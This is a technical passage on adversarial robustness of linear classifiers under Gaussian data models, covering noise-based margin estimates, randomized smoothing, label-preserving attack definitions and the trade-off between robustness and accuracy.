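These formulas don't contain d explicitly, but dimension affects how large a perturbation is relative to the input. A standard normal vector in d dimensions has a typical length of √d, so a radius of 0.1 is 1% of that length when d = 100 and 0.1% when d = 10,000. The boundary mass is 8% in both cases.

If the adversary's radius is instead a fixed fraction of the typical length, say ε = 0.01√d, the boundary mass of a hyperplane through the origin rises quickly with d, from 8% at d = 100 to 68% at d = 10,000 and 95% at d = 40,000. Results for data in the unit ball use yet another scale. Shrinking standard normal data to a typical length of 1 turns a radius of ε into ε/√d, and Lange and Vasilyan make this conversion before comparing their running time with earlier ones.

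In the class model, the signal may grow with dimension too. Kumano writes the budget as ρ√d, where ρ is a constant. Suppose that every coordinate of μ has absolute value m and that Σ = I. Then ‖μ‖ = m√d, and the classifier with w along μ has robust error Φ(−(m − ρ)√d). With m = 0.05 and d = 10,000, its error on unperturbed data is about 3 in 10 million, while its robust error is 2.3% at ρ = 0.03 and 84% at ρ = 0.06. As d increases further, the robust error tends to 0 if ρ is below m and to 1 if ρ is above m.

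### Measuring the margin with noise

Gaussian noise also provides a way to measure the distance from a point to the hyperplane without knowing w or b. Add normal noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate to a point at distance m from the hyperplane. The noise along w is normal with standard deviation s, so the point keeps its label with probability p = Φ(m/s). Solving for the distance gives

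m = sΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number t for which Φ(t) = p. For a linear classifier this is an identity in every dimension.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example in which noise with s = 0.1 flips the label in 1% of draws. The hyperplane is then 0.23 away. For a colour image with 3,072 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. The earlier bounds for random perturbations of fixed length gave the same ratio, but only approximately.

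In practice one estimates p by counting. With p = 0.99, 10,000 draws determine the distance to within about 2% (one standard error). The noise must be a suitable size, though. At s = 0.05 the same point would change its label fewer than twice in a million draws, so 10,000 draws would probably show only that the hyperplane is not very close. With a labelled test set, one can also estimate the robust error by counting a point as robust if the classifier labels it correctly and p exceeds Φ(ε/s).

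For a nonlinear classifier, the identity becomes an approximation with no guarantee. Ford and colleagues compared noise and attacks on several image networks and found that most test points were close to the linear prediction, but individual images can deviate a lot. For one picture of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 produced a particular wrong label in 0.1% of draws, which would put a flat boundary 0.246 away. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at a distance of 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

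To guarantee robustness, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) replaces a base classifier with a smoothed classifier, which outputs the label the base classifier is most likely to give when normal noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate is added to the input. For two classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that if this label has probability p > 1/2 at x, the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within l2 distance sΦ⁻¹(p) of x.

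The proof shows that the linear formula reappears because the worst-case base classifier is linear. Consider all base classifiers that output the label with probability p around x. When an adversary moves x by δ, the Neyman–Pearson lemma on optimal hypothesis tests implies that this probability falls most for a halfspace with its boundary perpendicular to δ. It drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s) for that halfspace, which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < sΦ⁻¹(p), and is at least as high for any other such classifier.

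If the base classifier is itself linear, smoothing leaves every label unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the hyperplane, as Cohen and colleagues also show. Smoothing is therefore useful for large networks but not for linear classifiers, whose margins are already easy to compute. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method certified correct labels for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, while standard accuracy was 67%. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It holds only with high probability, because sampling is the only way to estimate p for a network.

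### Heavy tails and bounded data

For other distributions the shift by ε remains valid, but Φ no longer describes the error. If b = 0 and x equals yμ plus noise whose distribution is symmetric about zero, the robust error is the probability that the noise along w exceeds the signal minus ε, whatever the shape of that distribution (ties aside). The shape does affect how much an attack raises the error. Lowering the distance from 6 to 5.5 standard deviations multiplies a normal tail by 19. It multiplies a Laplace tail by 2.0, and this factor is the same at every distance beyond the mean. If the tail probability is proportional to 1/t³, the factor is only 1.3, and it approaches 1 as t grows. Under heavy tails, then, an attack raises the error by only a small factor when the signal is strong, but the standard error is much larger to begin with. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial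 Robustness* (2020) derives limits for arbitrary classifiers that also depend on the moments of the class distributions and the lightness of their tails.

The O(ε) bound on boundary mass can fail outright, because a few extreme values can account for all of the variance while the rest of the data is crowded together. For example, a coordinate that equals 0 with probability 0.99 and 10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each has mean 0 and variance 1, but 99% of points lie exactly on the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to that axis.

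The robust error is different if the noise in the class model is bounded rather than Gaussian. For example, if the signal is 2 and the noise along w is uniform between −1 and 1, with ‖w‖ = 1, the robust error is zero up to ε = 1 and then rises linearly to one half at ε = 2. Gaussian noise with the same variance would give a standard error of 0.03% and a robust error of 4% at ε = 1.

Bounded data can satisfy the O(ε) bound, as uniform distributions on convex sets do after rescaling, but discrete data may not. If the coordinates of x are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the distribution is isotropic, but every point lies at distance exactly 1 from any hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to an axis, so the boundary mass jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 1. If w instead puts equal weight on all d coordinates, w·x/‖w‖ is close to normal for large d. The Gaussian value 2Φ(ε) − 1 then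 approximates the boundary mass well once ε is well above 2/√d, the spacing between possible values of w·x/‖w‖.

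## Perturbations that change the correct label

The robust 0-1 loss assumes that y, the correct label of x, is also correct at x + δ. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that this assumption is often false. If two points less than ε apart have opposite correct labels, a classifier that labels both correctly is still charged with an error at each under the robust loss, because each point can be perturbed into the other.

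As a result, even a perfect classifier can have a large robust error. Suppose a halfspace through the origin, with weights w* of length 1, labels standard normal inputs without noise. Its robust error equals its boundary mass, which is 38% at ε = 0.5, even though it labels every perturbed point correctly. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case with inputs made of bits. If the label is the parity of some of the bits, flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so the true rule has a robust error of 100% at a radius of one bit.

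The loss can also favour a useless classifier. In the Gaussian example, a constant classifier has a robust error of one half at every radius, which is lower than the robust error of w* once ε exceeds 0.67. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that a constant function minimises the robust error when the ball covers the whole input space. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this kind of insensitivity in image classifiers. They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers chose but not the class predicted by models provably robust to changes of that size.

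### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

*On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) proposes counting only consistent attacks, which change the classifier's output but leave the probability of each label under the true rule unchanged. Any other attack is inconsistent. If the true rule is linear with weights w*, and the probability of the positive label strictly increases with w*·x, a consistent perturbation δ must satisfy w*·δ = 0. The paper applies the same condition to noiseless labels.

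Let w be the learned weights, with no offset, and let w⊥ be the part of w orthogonal to w*. For a consistent δ, w·δ equals w⊥·δ, which ranges from −ε‖w⊥‖ to ε‖w⊥‖. Apart from ties, a consistent attack on x therefore exists exactly when

ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

This is the earlier margin condition with ‖w⊥‖ in place of ‖w‖, except that it also covers points the classifier already mislabels. If w is parallel to w*, then w⊥ = 0 and no consistent attack exists.

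For example, let w* = (1, 0), w = (0.8, 0.6) and ε = 0.5, so that w⊥ = (0, 0.6). The point (0.2, 0.2) has correct label +1 and learned score 0.28. The strongest ordinary attack moves it to (−0.2, −0.1), where the classifier outputs −1, which is the correct label there. A consistent attack moves the point straight down to (0.2, −0.3), where the true score is still 0.2 but the learned score is −0.02, so the classifier is wrong.

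When x is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, the probability that a consistent attack exists is

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

With Σ = I, this is 23.6% in the example. This figure includes points that the classifier already mislabels, where a consistent attack would correct the error. Two classifiers at the same angle to w* can differ in vulnerability. The one whose w⊥ lies in directions where the data vary little has a smaller denominator in the formula, so more of its points are open to attack.

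Vilucchio and colleagues compare three measures of error:

- The ordinary robust error allows every perturbation of length at most ε.
- The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. It includes points that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.
- The consistent boundary error counts only points that the classifier labels correctly until a consistent attack changes its output.

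The consistent boundary error is never larger than the consistent robust error, which is never larger than the ordinary robust error. With noiseless labels, the consistent robust error equals the standard error plus the consistent boundary error.

Let ρ = ‖w⊥‖/‖w‖, the sine of the angle between w and w*. With noiseless labels, the consistent robust error at radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at radius ρε. In the example, ρ = 0.6, so the consistent robust error at radius 0.5 equals the ordinary robust error at radius 0.3. For standard normal inputs, this error is 34.1%, while the ordinary robust error at radius 0.5 is 44.4%.

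Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the consistent robust error is at least ρ times the ordinary robust error at the same radius. This bound can fail for other distributions. Suppose the classifier is right on every point and all margins lie between 0.4 and 0.5. With ρ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary robust error is 100% and the consistent robust error is zero.

For a classifier learned from data, w⊥ is an estimation error. If the sample size n grows in proportion to the dimension d, even the best estimator leaves an angle between w and w* under the continuous priors on w* that the authors consider, so consistent attacks remain possible at any fixed ratio n/d. If the true weights are sparse or discrete, exact recovery may be possible above a critical ratio. For ordinary training with n = d, the authors find that a consistent attack needs a radius of about 1 on standard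 normal inputs to flip half the labels, which is only 1/√d of an input's typical length. With more data, the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary robust error, as expected, since the ordinary robust error can't fall to zero even when w is parallel to w*.

### Requiring only the label to stay the same

Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the correct label fixed. In the example, the point (1, −0.8) has correct label +1 and learned score 0.32. A consistent attack can change the learned score by at most 0.3, which is too little to make it negative. An ordinary attack can move the point to (0.6, −1.1), where the learned score is −0.18 and the correct label is still +1. The classifier is wrong there, but the consistent robust error doesn't count the point. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measures as conservative lower bounds on vulnerability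 to label-preserving attacks.

Suggala and colleagues require only that the correct label stay the same. They define it with a reference classifier, such as human vision or the Bayes optimal rule, which has the lowest possible standard error. They need a reference because many models, including the Gaussian class model, can produce either label at the same point. A perturbation is adversarial if the reference gives the same label before and after it, and the learned classifier agrees with the reference before the perturbation but not after. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but counts an already misclassified point as vulnerable to the zero perturbation.

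In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) describe consistent perturbations as ones that preserve the true label. For linear models, however, they enforce this by requiring δ to be orthogonal to w*, as Vilucchio and colleagues later did.

A different approach is to update the correct label as the point moves. Gourdeau and colleagues call this the exact-in-the-ball risk, the probability that the classifier disagrees with the true rule somewhere in the ball around x. They call the ordinary robust error the constant-in-the-ball risk. For standard normal inputs, ε = 0.5 and the same angle between w and w*, the definitions give the following values:

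| Measure | Learned classifier w | True classifier w* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 20.5% | 0 |
| Consistent boundary error | 13.6% | 0 |
| Consistent robust error | 34.1% | 0 |
| Robust error with the true label preserved | 43.1% | 0 |
| Ordinary robust error | 44.4% | 38.3% |
| Exact-in-the-ball risk | 56.3% | 0 |

Requiring the correct label to stay the same reduces the true classifier's error to zero but hardly changes the learned classifier's error. Most points that an ordinary adversary can exploit here can also be attacked without changing the correct label, though often in a slightly different direction. The fourth row includes points that were misclassified before any perturbation. Suggala and colleagues exclude these points, so the adversarial risk by their definition would be 22.6%.

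Suggala and colleagues prove that, under this definition, robustness need not conflict with accuracy. If the reference is a Bayes optimal rule and the learner may choose any measurable function, every minimiser of standard error plus a multiple of adversarial risk is Bayes optimal. The same holds under the ordinary definition when some Bayes optimal rule is constant within distance ε of almost every point. If no such rule exists, putting a large enough weight on adversarial risk produces classifiers that are not Bayes optimal.

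They illustrate this with points spread evenly over two squares. The majority label has probability 0.7 in each square, and the Bayes boundary is at l∞ distance 1 from both. Linear classifiers trained against the ordinary adversary kept the optimal standard error of 0.3 up to ε = 1. Beyond that radius, the standard error could rise.

A low standard error does not guarantee a low adversarial risk, even when perturbations must preserve the true label. Suggala and colleagues consider Gaussian classes whose mean μ has only k nonzero coordinates, and a classifier that adds weights of ±1/√(d − k) on the irrelevant ones. If ‖μ‖ is large enough, these weights raise the standard error by at most 2 percentage points. But an l∞ perturbation of size 2‖μ‖²/√(d − k), which is tiny in high dimensions, makes the classifier misclassify at least 95% of points. This matters less for l2 attacks, because the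 same perturbation applied to all the irrelevant coordinates has Euclidean length 2‖μ‖², which exceeds the distance 2‖μ‖ between the class means whenever ‖μ‖ > 1.

### Overparameterisation

Vilucchio and colleagues use consistent attacks to study whether models with more parameters are more vulnerable. In their setup, a linear rule labels a hidden vector z with d coordinates, and the learner receives p noisy features of z. When p is at least d, d of the features are coordinates of z plus noise and the rest are pure noise. The noise variance of each feature is 1/p, so the useful features become less noisy as p grows. The adversary moves z without changing its true score.

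Whether the error rises or falls with p/n depends on how it is measured. With the ridge penalty (a penalty on ‖w‖²) and the training radius tuned for each setting, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly as p/n increased. The consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster with more examples per dimension. Extra features reduced the standard error by more than they increased the boundary error. These results come from exact high-dimensional formulas and simulations at d = 500.

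Two-layer ReLU neural networks with 256 hidden units showed the same pattern. They were trained on data from this model, with d = 1,000 and between 1,000 and 16,000 features, and tested with perturbations of z about 5% as long as z. Adding features raised the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error but lowered the consistent robust error.

Results were more mixed on images of handwritten digits (0 against 1) and clothing (sandals against ankle boots), with labels generated by a linear rule fitted to random features of the images. The consistent boundary error again rose with overparameterisation, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples. Because the true rule was linear by construction, these experiments don't show how often attacks on natural images preserve the correct label.

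The paper also includes a proposition that, for logistic loss and l2 attacks, both consistent trends reverse as p/n tends to infinity. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the model. In the proof, the correlation between the learned and true scores shrinks in proportion to √(d/p), so the standard error approaches one half. But under a heavy ridge penalty, logistic regression gives weights close to a multiple of the sum of yx over the training examples. A direct calculation for these weights with n = 2d shows that the correlation tends to about 0.75 as p grows, and the standard error to about 23%. The pure-noise features add almost nothing to the score of a new point. The trends at moderate p/n are better supported, because the simulations also show them.

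### The case for the ordinary loss

The ordinary loss is more practical because computing it at x requires only the classifier and the label of x. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball risk but acknowledge this advantage, and add that the ordinary definition still works when no true rule exists. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) likewise calls the ordinary version more convenient because the true class is usually unknown outside the training set. Restricting attacks to consistent perturbations requires knowing the direction of w*, which the learner is trying to find. Donhauser and colleagues point out that in noiseless linear regression, training against consistent perturbations would recover the true weights.

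Training against ordinary perturbations acts like adding label noise near the true boundary, because some perturbed points cross it. In an l∞ experiment by Donhauser and colleagues, perturbations of size 0.1 moved about 8% of the training points across the boundary. Even so, classifiers trained with consistent and with ordinary perturbations had similar robust errors, and both did better with a ridge penalty than without one.

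The ordinary robust error is also an upper bound on every version that limits the adversary to some of the perturbations in the ball. If it is 5%, the label-preserving and consistent robust errors are at most 5%. The bound may be very loose, as the true classifier in the table shows. It does not apply to the exact-in-the-ball risk, which is higher than the ordinary robust error for the learned classifier in the table. In that example, a point can be safe from the ordinary adversary and still have a neighbour across the true boundary that the classifier mislabels.

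Much of the disagreement disappears when the classes are well separated. If the labels are noiseless and the true label is constant within ε of almost every point, then the ordinary, label-preserving and exact-in-the-ball errors are equal. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) therefore recommends choosing the definition to suit the problem, and considers the ordinary one more appropriate under a strong margin assumption and the exact-in-the-ball one more appropriate when much of the data lies near the true boundary. It is not always clear which case applies. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fails the separation condition for l∞ perturbations larger than those in common use. They consider the question open for perturbations of the usual sizes.

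## The best robust classifier and its cost in accuracy

The formulas so far give the robust error of a given hyperplane. Finding the classifier with the lowest robust error is harder than finding the best classifier without an adversary, which outputs the more likely label at each x (the Bayes rule). With an adversary, the best label at one point depends on the labels at others, because relabelling a small region affects every point within ε of it. It is also not obvious that the best classifier is linear.

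For two round Gaussian classes it is linear, as Dobriban and colleagues proved. In the Gaussian class model with Σ = I and ε < ‖μ‖, no classifier of any kind has a lower robust error than

sign((1 − ε/‖μ‖) μ·x − q/2), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

At ε = 0, the best robust classifier is the usual Bayes rule. For positive ε, it is the Bayes rule for two classes whose means have each moved a distance ε towards the other, and the lowest robust error equals the Bayes error of those closer classes. If ε is at least ‖μ‖, the adversary can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than one that always outputs the more common label. These results assume the learner knows μ and Σ. A later section covers estimating them.

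### Why a hyperplane is best for round classes

Any classifier divides the input space into a region S₊, where it outputs +1, and a region S₋, where it outputs −1. An adversary can fool it at a positive point exactly when that point is within ε of S₋. So the robust error on the positive class is the probability that a point from that class falls in S₋ expanded by ε in every direction. The same holds for the negative class and S₊. The proof replaces the two regions with halfspaces without increasing either error.

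The argument begins with Gaussian isoperimetry, the fact that among all sets with a given probability under a round Gaussian distribution, halfspaces gain the least probability when expanded. With unit variance, expanding a set of probability p by a distance ε raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε), with equality for halfspaces. For example, the half-line beyond 2 has probability 2.3% under a standard normal, and expanding it by 0.5 raises this to 6.7%. The same expansion raises two symmetric tails with the same total probability to 7.5%, because they grow at two edges.

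Let H₋ be the halfspace perpendicular to μ, on the negative side, that has the same probability as S₋ under the positive class. Let H₊ be the opposite-facing halfspace that has the same probability as S₊ under the negative class. By isoperimetry, expanding H₋ and H₊ gives no more error than expanding S₋ and S₊.

H₋ and H₊ might overlap, which would do no harm, or leave a gap, whose points would have no label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma rules out a gap. It shows that, among sets with a fixed probability under the positive class, the one with the highest probability under the negative class consists of the points where the ratio of the negative density to the positive density is largest. For round Gaussians this ratio depends only on μ·x, so the set is H₋. Under the negative class, H₋ is therefore at least as probable as S₋, while H₊ is exactly as probable as S₊. Since S₋ and S₊ have total probability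 1, the two halfspaces have total probability at least 1, so they cover the whole space. Any hyperplane perpendicular to μ inside the overlap divides the space into two valid regions, and trimming the overlap in this way can only lower the errors.

The search is now one-dimensional. Let c be the position of the hyperplane along μ/‖μ‖, and let m = ‖μ‖ − ε. The robust error is

πΦ(c − m) + (1 − π)Φ(−c − m),

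which is the ordinary error for two normal classes with means m and −m and variance 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = q/(2m), the rule in the theorem.

The choice of H₋ and H₊ does not depend on ε, so for any classifier, even a deep network, there is a single hyperplane perpendicular to μ that does at least as well on each class at every radius, including zero. Shifting such a hyperplane along μ therefore gives every optimal tradeoff between standard and robust error.

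Dobriban and colleagues also ask whether a nearly optimal classifier must be nearly linear. For one-dimensional data, they prove that the robust error is at least the standard Bayes error plus a term that grows as the classifier's regions depart from half-lines. But when ε is small, this extra term is proportional to ε, and even the best robust classifier's error exceeds the standard Bayes error by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The bound therefore allows nearly optimal classifiers whose regions are not close to half-lines.

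### Unequal class sizes

When the classes are balanced, q = 0 and the best hyperplane passes through the midpoint at every radius. The same classifier minimises both standard and robust error, so optimising for robustness does not reduce standard accuracy.

When one class is more common, the best hyperplane lies closer to the rarer class, at distance |q|/(2‖μ‖) from the midpoint without an adversary and |q|/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)) with one. The attack makes x less informative, so the best rule relies more on the class frequencies. In the earlier example from Dobriban and colleagues, with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the offset was close to the standard optimum. Moving the hyperplane further towards the rare class gives these values:

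| Classifier | Position c | Standard error | Robust error | Standard error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimum | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 37.9% |
| Lowest sum of the two errors | 0.98 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 49.4% |
| Robust optimum | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65.0% |
| Always −1 | – | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

The robust optimum has a standard error 2.5 percentage points higher than the standard optimum and a robust error 2.2 points lower. The compromise in the second row achieves nearly three quarters of that reduction in robust error with less than a quarter of the increase in standard error. Such compromises have no closed formula in general, but Dobriban and colleagues show that a linear rule is still optimal for any weighted average of robust errors at radii below ‖μ‖.

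The robust optimum loses accuracy only on the rare positive class. It mislabels almost two thirds of unperturbed positive points, while its standard error on the common class falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. Its robust error is only 1.4 points below that of a classifier that ignores x. At ε = 0.8, the hyperplane moves out to 3.47, where it mislabels over 99% of unperturbed positive points and is nearly a constant classifier. For small radii, the loss of accuracy is slight. At ε = 0.1, the robust optimum's standard error is only 0.04 points above the minimum.

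### Unequal variances

For balanced classes with any covariance Σ, Bhagoji and colleagues derive a lower bound on robust error from what the adversary can do. If a positive point and a negative point are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of the two. If the adversary can pair off a share κ of each class in this way, every classifier has a robust error of at least κ/2. Finding the largest possible κ is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the best way to match one distribution with another. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is exact when the classifier can be any measurable function, whether or not the data are Gaussian.

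For Gaussian classes the best pairing is simple. The adversary shifts every positive point by −z and every negative point by z, then pairs points that land in the same place. The best z brings the two classes as close together as possible:

minimise s(z) = √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

This is a convex program. If s* is its minimum value, the lowest robust error is Φ(−s*). Bhagoji and colleagues state the program for a wide range of constraints on z, including a bound on any l_p norm with p ≥ 1.

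The Euclidean case has a nearly explicit solution. For 0 < ε < ‖μ‖, the best z uses the full budget, and at that z the gradient of s² is parallel to z. In other words, Σ⁻¹(μ − z) = z/τ for some τ > 0. Let w be the left-hand side, which is also the weight vector of the Bayes rule for the shifted classes. Then z = τw, and substituting this into Σw = μ − z gives (Σ + τI)w = μ. The solution is

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖ = ε.

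As τ increases from zero, τ‖w‖ rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖, so each radius below ‖μ‖ has exactly one τ.

Kumano gives a short proof that no classifier has a lower robust error than this one. As noted earlier, a classifier's robust error is never below its standard error on the shifted classes, so the robust error is at least the Bayes error for those classes. The classifier w achieves this Bayes error. Since z is parallel to w and has length ε, this shift is also the worst possible attack against w, so w's robust error equals the lower bound. Kumano also shows that every other direction of w gives a higher robust error.

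The proof also works for unequal classes, with −q/2 as the offset, so it gives the theorem for round classes in a few lines. The isoperimetric argument is still useful because it lets us compare classifiers class by class and at every radius at once. Dobriban and colleagues extend their theorem to other covariances only when μ lies in the directions of smallest variance. If that variance is λ, the offset in their formula should be λq/2 instead of the paper's √λ·q/2.

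When Σ is diagonal with variances σ_j², the weight on coordinate j is μ_j/(σ_j² + τ). Without an adversary, τ = 0 and coordinates with a small variance can receive very large weights. As ε grows, τ becomes large relative to the variances, and the direction of w approaches that of μ.

The same rule is the ordinary Bayes rule for data with added Gaussian noise of variance τ in every coordinate. For Σ = I, τ = ε/(‖μ‖ − ε), which equals 1 in the example with unequal classes. Dobriban and colleagues propose a larger variance, ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖ − ε)² − 1, which equals 3 in that example. The Bayes error on the noisy data then equals the lowest robust error, but the hyperplane is at 2.77 instead of 1.39, and its robust error on the original data is 19.8%.

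Unequal variances can make the trade-off severe even when the classes are balanced. Let μ = (2, 0.2), Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and ε = 0.5. In each coordinate the mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the two coordinates are equally informative without an attack.

| Classifier | w | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimum, τ = 0 | (2, 20) | 0.2% | 76.6% |
| Compromise, τ = 0.05 | (1.90, 3.33) | 1.0% | 9.3% |
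| Robust optimum, τ = 0.30 | (1.54, 0.65) | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The standard optimum gives the second coordinate ten times the weight of the first, although the class means are only 0.4 apart in the second. The adversary's best shift is z = (0.46, 0.19), which removes 97% of the mean in the second coordinate and 23% in the first. The second coordinate then does little to separate the classes, so the robust optimum is only slightly better than a classifier that ignores it.

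The compromise is the best rule for a radius of about 0.19. At ε = 0.5 it still provides over 95% of the reduction in robust error, with about half of the increase in standard error. A designer who is unsure how large the adversary's perturbations can be could reasonably choose it.

### When robustness costs accuracy

These results show that, in the Gaussian class model with 0 < ε < ‖μ‖, the same hyperplane minimises both standard and robust error only if the classes are balanced and μ is an eigenvector of Σ (Σμ is a multiple of μ).

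The condition on Σ is weaker than requiring equal variances. If μ = (2, 0) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the best weight vector is (1, 0) at every radius below 2, because the second coordinate doesn't help separate the classes. Kumano proves the corresponding accuracy-loss theorem for linear transformers, neural networks that read labelled examples of a new task and then label a further point. With unlimited training tasks and examples, adversarial training raises their error on unperturbed inputs exactly when ε > 0 and μ has nonzero components along principal directions of Σ with at least two different variances. More data cannot remove this increase in error, because the standard and robust optima differ.

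Kumano's experiments agree closely with the formula. The tasks had 100 dimensions, ten of which carried signal, each with a different variance, and the perturbation radius was 0.8. With 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 examples per task, an adversarially trained model had a standard error of 6.0% and a robust error of 22.4%. The formula gives 5.7% and 22.2% for the robust optimum. Ordinary training produced a standard error of 1.6% and a robust error of 54.9%, whereas the standard optimum has errors of 0.7% and 94.6%. The ordinary model was less fragile than the standard optimum because training had not quite reached that optimum. On binary tasks made from two photograph collections, adversarial training raised the standard error of more conventional transformers by 10 and 3 percentage points and lowered their robust error by 25 and 39 points.

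The best-known early argument that robustness reduces accuracy came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Its model, as Dobriban and colleagues describe it, has one feature equal to +1 or −1 that usually matches the label y, and many Gaussian features that are only weakly correlated with y. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with mean 0.03y and variance 1. On unperturbed data, a classifier that adds up the weak features has an error of Φ(−3), or 0.13%, compared with 5% for one that uses only the strong feature. An l∞ adversary with a budget of 0.03 per coordinate can erase the signal in the weak features completely but hardly affects the strong one. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must rely on the strong feature and accept its 5% error.

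The argument depends heavily on the norm. Erasing all the weak features requires an l2 perturbation of length 3, while flipping the strong feature requires a length of only 1. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the sum of the weak features, which is the more accurate of the two classifiers, is also the more robust, with a robust error of 0.6% compared with 5% for the strong feature.

Bhagoji and colleagues trace conflicts between accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between the geometry of the data and that of the adversary. If Σ = I and the adversary has an l∞ budget of ε, the best attack shifts each coordinate of the class means toward zero by ε, or to zero if its absolute value is at most ε. The direction of the best classifier then usually changes with ε, even for balanced classes. Under l2, the direction stays the same because the classes and the perturbation ball are both round.

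A classifier can sometimes become more robust without losing accuracy. Suppose the data lie in a subspace, as when some pixels are always black. Weights on those pixels have no effect on unperturbed images, but they increase ‖w‖ and let the adversary change the score more. Setting them to zero leaves the standard error unchanged and can only lower the robust error. Dobriban and colleagues prove a version of this for any classifier, norm and distribution. When the last coordinates are always zero, a classifier does at least as well if it treats them as zero even after an attack.

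### Where a single hyperplane is no longer best

Linear rules are optimal here because both classes are single Gaussian clouds of the same shape. With three such classes in a row, the natural extension uses two parallel hyperplanes and assigns the slab between them to the middle class. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best slab can appear abruptly, because it is either absent or wider than 2ε. If a slab is no wider than 2ε, the adversary can push every point out of it, so no middle-class point is classified correctly under attack and the slab only adds errors on the outer classes.

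Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 1, and the two outer classes are equally common. Without an adversary, the best rule starts predicting the middle class when its share of the data exceeds 23%. At ε = 0.4, the best rule of this type does not predict the middle class until its share reaches about 42%, when it is already the most common class. The two thresholds then jump from 0 to about −2.3 and 2.3, so the rule goes from never predicting the middle class to predicting it for about 94% of unperturbed points. With two classes, the best hyperplane instead moves continuously for every radius below ‖μ‖.

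Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that two parallel hyperplanes are optimal among all classifiers in this setting. They prove this when the middle class is sufficiently rare. They also prove that the best parallel pair does at least as well as any classifier that never predicts the middle class or that keeps its two outer regions more than 2ε apart. The two-class proof replaces any classifier with a linear one that is at least as good on every class. This argument does not extend to all three-class classifiers, because they give a nonlinear one that no pair of parallel hyperplanes matches on all three classes. That classifier does not disprove the conjecture, because its overall robust error is 71%, compared with 50% for the best parallel pair. Dobriban and colleagues do not expect parallel hyperplanes to be optimal if the three means do not lie on a line.

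Linear classifiers can do poorly when the classes have different covariances, even if there are only two classes. Suppose the classes are balanced, positive points are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and negative points are normal with mean 0 and variance 25. At ε = 0.5, the best single threshold has a robust error of 37.4%. Predicting +1 between −2.38 and 2.38 lowers this to 24.8%, because the negative class extends on both sides of the positive class.

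The loss in accuracy can also be large. Dobriban and colleagues cite a result by Richardson and Weiss (2020) that as the smallest variance of one class shrinks to zero, almost all of its points end up close to the Bayes boundary. For example, suppose the means are again equal and the standard deviations are 0.01 and 1. The Bayes rule assigns only the interval from −0.03 to 0.03 to the narrow class, and its standard error is 1.3%. At ε = 0.1 an adversary can push every point of the narrow class out of this interval, so the overall robust error is 55%. Widening the interval to run from −0.13 to 0.13 lowers the robust error to 9% but raises the standard error to 5%.

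When each class consists of several clusters, the ratio between the largest perturbations that nonlinear and linear classifiers withstand can grow without limit. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies round Gaussian clusters whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are K clusters, half in each class, and ignore the noise around the centres. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a classifier that finds the nearest centre can withstand perturbations of length up to √2/2, about 0.71. For a hyperplane, the average margin over the centres is at most 1/√K by Cauchy–Schwarz, so at least one centre has a margin no larger than 1/√K. The two limits are equal for two clusters, but with 100 clusters the best hyperplane withstands perturbations of length only 0.1.

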